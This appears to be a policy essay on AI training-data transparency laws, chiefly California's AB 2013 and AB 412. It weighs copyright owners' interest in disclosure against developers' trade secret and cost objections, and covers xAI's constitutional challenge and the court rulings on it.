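AB 2013 does not define "high-level summary". In *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, Crowell & Moring asked whether a developer could comply by stating that it had trained on a large body of internet text and images. The phrase was a concession to industry. An earlier draft required developers to provide "a description", according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

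Shen and colleagues, who work at Stanford, first sorted disclosures by how much they reveal. Descriptions of the data reveal least. Next comes "membership access", which means a yes or no answer about whether a particular item is in the data, followed by samples and then the full dataset. They then worked out the minimum that each aim of transparency policy requires and compared it with what AB 2013 and EU law demand. They identified three gaps:

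- The specification gap lies between a law's aims and the disclosures it requires. To protect copyright, owners need at least membership access, and no current policy provides it. The TRAIN Act and AB 412 would each have given owners a form of it.
- The enforcement gap lies between the duty on paper and what anyone can make developers do. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with US food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later gave up random checks.
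- The impact gap lies between disclosure and any change in behaviour. After the US required food companies to label sesame, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to face a penalty for reporting too much.

AB 2013 does not specify who enforces it. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The novelist could sue under the same law only if she had lost money because of the missing disclosure, rather than the training, and she could not collect penalties. Full disclosure invites copyright suits, which cost far more than these penalties, so a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

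The largest companies posted disclosures when the law took effect. OpenAI published a short document naming broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, and wrote that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every required item. Shen and colleagues judged all three disclosures too general to protect copyright. xAI sued to block the law.

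Google's wording is much like the wording on the sesame labels. A company can safely write "may include" about any product, and copyright owners learn nothing from it.

This part of the paper is a case study of four large companies in the law's first weeks. Shen and colleagues did not check the statements against the data or count how many smaller developers had complied. Their findings are good evidence of what big developers considered sufficient, and they fit what happened in Europe. OpenAI's later EU summary, despite its omissions, was more specific because the Commission's form required details. California has no standard form, and Shen and colleagues recommend one.

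### What an owner can do with the answer

Even if the novelist learns that the developer used her first book, none of these measures would prohibit the use or entitle her to payment. If training is fair use, she has no legal claim to support with that evidence. AGG raised this objection to the TRAIN Act, and opponents of AB 412 made the same point.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that fair use depends on the facts, as the Anthropic case showed. The novelist would need to find out that her books came from a pirate library. Under Schiff's bills and AB 412, she would learn which works the developer used, but not where it got them unless the dataset was publicly available online. AB 2013 covers the sources of datasets but not the works in them. She needs both facts, and the TRAIN Act might supply them if the developer handed over its copy of her book, since the file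 could contain traces of its origin. But the developer could send a list instead.

Knowing that her work was in the data would also help if the model produced something close to it. Similarity alone does not prove infringement, because two people can write similar things independently. The owner must show that the other side copied her work or at least had access to it. A bestselling author can point to her sales, but few people have read a self-published novel. AGG describes training as "only evidence of access", but this author lacks such evidence. She could not safely infer from the output that the model had trained on her work, either. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word without having trained on them.

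In one case, an owner who found out about the use did win a ruling. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, trained its software on memos built from Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions, after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Thomson Reuters found out and sued. In 2025 a federal judge rejected Ross's fair use defence, partly because Ross was building a direct competitor. An appeal court heard arguments in June 2026. The case is only a partial guide for the novelist, since Ross's product was a search tool and the disclosure measures cover generative AI.

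Disclosure could also lead to a licence. The Concept Art Association, one of AB 412's sponsors, argued that a developer and an artist who both know about a use can make a deal, and that telling an artist their work was not used would protect developers from unfounded claims. But a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to pay, and an author whose novel is one among millions has almost no bargaining power. Publishers and writers' groups could negotiate for many authors at once, and a public database would help them do this much more than confidential answers to individuals would.

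AGG argues that customers offer more hope, because demand for "ethically sourced AI" could make licensing profitable. It cites polling in which 79% of US respondents supported a law requiring transparency about training data. But people who support a law in a poll may not pay more for a different chatbot. Shen and colleagues add that customers can punish a developer only if they have an alternative, and most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Business customers worried about lawsuits may be choosier.

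Schiff's bills would give the novelist the earliest warning, but it would come only 30 days before the model's release, which is too late for the consent Turkewitz wants.

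## Do trade secrets and cost justify withholding training data?

In 2023 the US Copyright Office asked whether developers should have to keep records of their training data and disclose them to copyright owners. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, said no, except in litigation. CCIA (2023) argued that people have no such duty (film directors need not publish the mood boards that inspired their sets), that keeping the records would take too much effort, and that owners would have little use for them. It did not argue in that answer that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but companies and other trade bodies now rely heavily on that argument.

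Elsewhere in the same filing, CCIA told the Office that outsiders have no reliable way to establish whether a model trained on a particular work. It also wrote that when a model's output resembles a protected work, a court can check the training data to find out whether the system had access to that work. The comparison with film directors is also loose, since a director who downloaded pirated films for inspiration would have copied them too.

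### Which parts of the data are trade secrets?

Developers can usually show that they took reasonable steps to protect the information, which is one part of the legal test for a trade secret. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the company's lawsuit against AB 2013, describes confidentiality agreements for all employees, access only for staff who need a particular dataset, and simulated security breaches. Whether the information has value to rivals is harder to establish and depends on what the developer would have to reveal.

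Developers have the strongest trade secret claim over how they filter and weight their data. Two companies can start from the same web archive and build very different models, depending on which pages they discard and how much code they mix in with the novels. Finding a good mixture takes many expensive experiments, which a rival could skip if it knew the result. Robertson (2026) reports in *Proprietary AI data labels are often unprotected trade secrets* that Matthew Kohel, a partner at the law firm Saul Ewing, also sees commercially valuable secrets in data filtering and dataset creation. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* rejects trade secrets as a "blanket excuse", but it asks developers to disclose their filtering steps, which is hard to justify on copyright grounds alone. A novelist has a complaint if a developer copied her book into its collection,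 even if it later filtered the book out. If the model recited her book, she would need to know more, such as how often it appeared in the data, because models tend to memorise works that are repeated many times.

The argument for keeping sources' names secret is stronger for some sources than for others. xAI argued that if it named its sources, competitors would "immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". It gave the example of a legal AI model, for which every developer would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal site, or the Government Publishing Office. Those two names are not very secret, since any law librarian could suggest them. xAI's other example, a private collection of legal briefs, is better. A developer does lose something by naming useful data that nobody else knows about, although it loses much less if it has an exclusive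 licence.

Hiding a source can also be valuable because it prevents lawsuits, but a court might well decide that trade secret law doesn't protect that kind of value. For example, the public learned only through discovery that Anthropic had downloaded books from Library Genesis. Meta had also used that library, so naming it would hardly have helped a competitor. The secrecy was valuable mainly because it kept the books' copyright owners from suing.

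To justify withholding lists of works, the industry argues that a dataset can be a protected "compilation". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made this argument in a letter against AB 412 (BSA, 2026). Courts have accepted that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret. But a company that copies millions of books from a pirate library has selected almost nothing, and a rival would learn little more from a list of the titles than from the library's name. A few thousand mathematics problems that experts chose for the last stage of training are different, because choosing them took skill. In either case, the company could say whether it used a particular novel without revealing the compilation.

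Supporters of disclosure sometimes overstate their case too. Transparency Coalition's *Why Training Data Is Not a Trade Secret* compares the information the group wants disclosed to the ingredients label on food, but ingredients can be trade secrets. In 2002, a federal appeals court held that a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each cigarette brand took their trade secrets without compensation. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI treats material it obtained from other people as proprietary. But information about things a company doesn't own, such as a list of its customers, can still be that company's secret.

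There is still good reason to distrust very broad trade secrecy claims. According to Lawfare, companies have made such claims over fracking chemicals, workforce diversity figures and the software that US courts use in sentencing. International law does little to settle the limits of these claims. *Into Uncharted Waters*, a policy paper critical of secrecy in AI, points out that TRIPS, which Turkewitz worked on, has no clear framework of exceptions for trade secrets.

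Developers already share some of this information. A developer that licenses a photo archive or a newspaper tells the owner which works it wants, and a confidentiality clause can keep the details from competitors. The trade secret argument is therefore much stronger against publishing a list of training data than against answering an owner who asks about their own works.

### Could developers identify every work?

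The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed AB 412 mainly because it thought developers could not comply. In a letter to a California Senate committee, EFF (2026) wrote that the Copyright Office has no system for mass automated searches of registered works. Owners can register photographs or newsletters in groups, giving little information about each item. On the photo site Flickr, registered pictures may appear alongside unregistered ones. An owner can also register a work after the developer has checked for it. In a post in Techdirt's *Ai training stories*, EFF added that software companies can register code without making it public, so a developer would have nothing to compare.

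These objections are convincing against a duty to list every registered work, but much weaker against the duty to list web addresses that the French task force proposed. A crawler needs the address of each page it collects, so a developer can publish those addresses without working out who owns the contents or whether they are registered. But an address list would not help the novelist whose books came from a pirate library, and it would show rivals which pages the developer had crawled.

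A developer that answers questions about named works also avoids most of the difficulties EFF raises, because the owner supplies the title and proof of registration. AB 412 combined such a request system with a duty to document copyrighted material, according to GovBuddy's *AB 412* (2026), and EFF's best points are about the documentation duty. BSA also objected to the requests, writing that registration numbers almost never appear in training data and that developers break data into tokens before training on it.

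Neither problem rules out a search. A developer can look for sentences from the book instead of its number, and software can turn tokens back into text. CCIA told the Copyright Office that developers already remove duplicates, which requires comparing documents across a dataset. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, lets people trace phrases in its OLMo models' answers to matching passages in trillions of tokens of training data. Cropped or recoloured pictures are harder to find, and a developer cannot search data it has deleted. A law could require developers to keep records from now on, but it could not recover what they have already deleted.

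EFF's other main concern was small developers. AB 412 covered anyone who made a generative model available to Californians, with exemptions for universities and governments but not for hobbyists, non-profits or open-source projects. EFF expected large companies to hire compliance staff and some small ones to give up. Disclosure is a serious problem for someone who downloads a model and adjusts it at home, because she has never seen most of the data behind it. The EU addresses this by requiring a company that modifies another developer's model to describe only the data it added. A general exemption for non-profits would go too far, because it would have covered EleutherAI and the pirated books in the Pile, although the volunteers disclosed their sources anyway.

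Some of the cost came from the bill's drafting. BSA complained of "unbounded liability", and a developer that failed to answer 1,000 owners could have faced penalties of $1 million a day. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) objected that the bill covered internal systems that the public never uses. Legislators could fix the first problem by capping penalties, as the CLEAR Act does. The second is less clear-cut, since a company can infringe copyright by copying works for a system it uses only internally.

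EFF also thought the bill unnecessary, because copyright owners were already suing and courts had made assumptions against developers when the contents of training data were unclear. That does not help an owner who lacks the initial evidence that her work was used, which she needs in order to sue.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. It asked the court to stop California from demanding more.

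xAI made three constitutional claims against AB 2013. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and xAI argued that publishing a trade secret destroys it. The law offers no payment and no way to mark anything as confidential. xAI also claimed a First Amendment right not to state facts it would rather keep private, and said consumers learn more from tests of a model than from a description of its data. Finally, it argued that the law was too vague because a developer could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages.

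Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it had conceded that AI companies' datasets often overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

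xAI's case may also have suffered because OpenAI and Anthropic published their AB 2013 disclosures without suing. The law firm Jones Walker observed in Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* that this left xAI needing to explain why its situation was different. This is weaker evidence against xAI than it looks, because Shen and colleagues found those disclosures too general to help copyright owners, and disclosures that general reveal few trade secrets.

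Jones Walker found xAI's argument about older models more interesting, because AB 2013 applies to systems released since 2022. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company has no takings claim over information it submits knowing that the government may disclose it. On that reasoning, xAI has a better claim for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4.

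The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Judge Bernal thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between products. The law therefore had to pass only an intermediate test, which requires it to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He did not accept that the information was useless to consumers, but he had too little evidence to decide whether California had required more disclosure than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, which was not enough for an injunction. On xAI's separate claim that the law was vague, he noted that the company had used the word "dataset" freely in its own complaint.

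xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November, so developers must still publish their summaries. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The appeal is only about the temporary block, and the trial court has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

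The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports California. Its brief, described on the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* page (2026), argues that courts should be lenient toward laws that give consumers accurate information about products. The appeals court in that case, the Ninth Circuit, recently let California make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused the state's rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the judges treat training data similarly, California can probably require dataset names and collection dates with less legal risk than an explanation of how each dataset serves the model's purpose.

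Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that some legal experts fear a broad ruling for the company could bring down AI transparency laws across the country. But a win for California would not automatically protect a law like AB 412. The state defends AB 2013 as a way to inform consumers, whereas under AB 412 a developer would answer a novelist privately, which does not help consumers choose a chatbot. California would have to persuade a court that the novelist's interest in licensing or enforcing her copyright is also important enough to justify disclosure.

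### What owners and rivals would learn

Disclosure can take several forms, and some of them reveal much more to competitors than others.

| Form of disclosure | What a copyright owner learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing with a regulator | Nothing, unless the regulator acts on it or answers her questions | Nothing, unless the filing leaks |
| Searchable public index | Whether her works are in the data, and possibly where the copies came from | Whether any work it searches for is there, but not the filtering or weighting |
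| Disclosure on request | Whether her own works are there, if she asks and the developer searches properly | Only whether the developer used works the rival owns |
| Broad public summary | The kinds of data, and perhaps some sources to check | The same, most of which it could have guessed |

The industry prefers broad summaries, at least when the alternative is AB 412. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition it led, praised AB 2013 for balancing transparency and confidentiality (CalChamber, 2025), and BSA made a similar point the following June. xAI's lawyers called the same law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It is hard to accept both descriptions, though the trade bodies had an obvious reason to praise a law already in force.

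A public index would help copyright owners who don't suspect that their work was used, as *The Atlantic*'s search tool did. But a competitor could run thousands of searches and reconstruct part of the collection. The developer would lose little competitive advantage if the collection were a pirate library, but might lose a lot if it were a carefully chosen private dataset.

Confidential filing protects developers best, but it concentrates the risk of theft. Villasenor (2025), in *John Villasenor Judiciary Subcommittee Testimony*, warned Congress that leading AI companies are already "ripe targets for trade secret theft". A government office holding all their inventories would be another target. Confidential filing would also do little for owners if the office only checked that each form was complete, as the EU's AI Office does.

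A regulator could do more by running searches for owners. The novelist would submit her book, and the regulator would tell her whether it was in a developer's data and where the copy came from, without revealing anything to competitors. The regulator would need money, technical staff and good security. Developers could reduce the danger of a leak by filing digital fingerprints instead of the works themselves, but fingerprints of whole files would miss short excerpts, so the regulator would sometimes need access to the full text.

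Courts already allow limited disclosure of training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI obtained the right to inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. xAI cited the order as evidence that such data is valuable and secret, but the order also shows that a developer can let the other side examine the data without handing it to competitors. However, the authors had to sue to get this access, and they had lawyers and experts to search the data.

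Disclosure on request would be cheaper than a regulator's search service and would reveal almost as little to rivals, but the copyright owner has to trust the answer. If a developer tells a novelist that it did not find her book, she cannot tell whether the book was never there, the search was careless or the developer lied. An independent auditor could test the system by submitting works known to be in the data and checking how many the developer finds.
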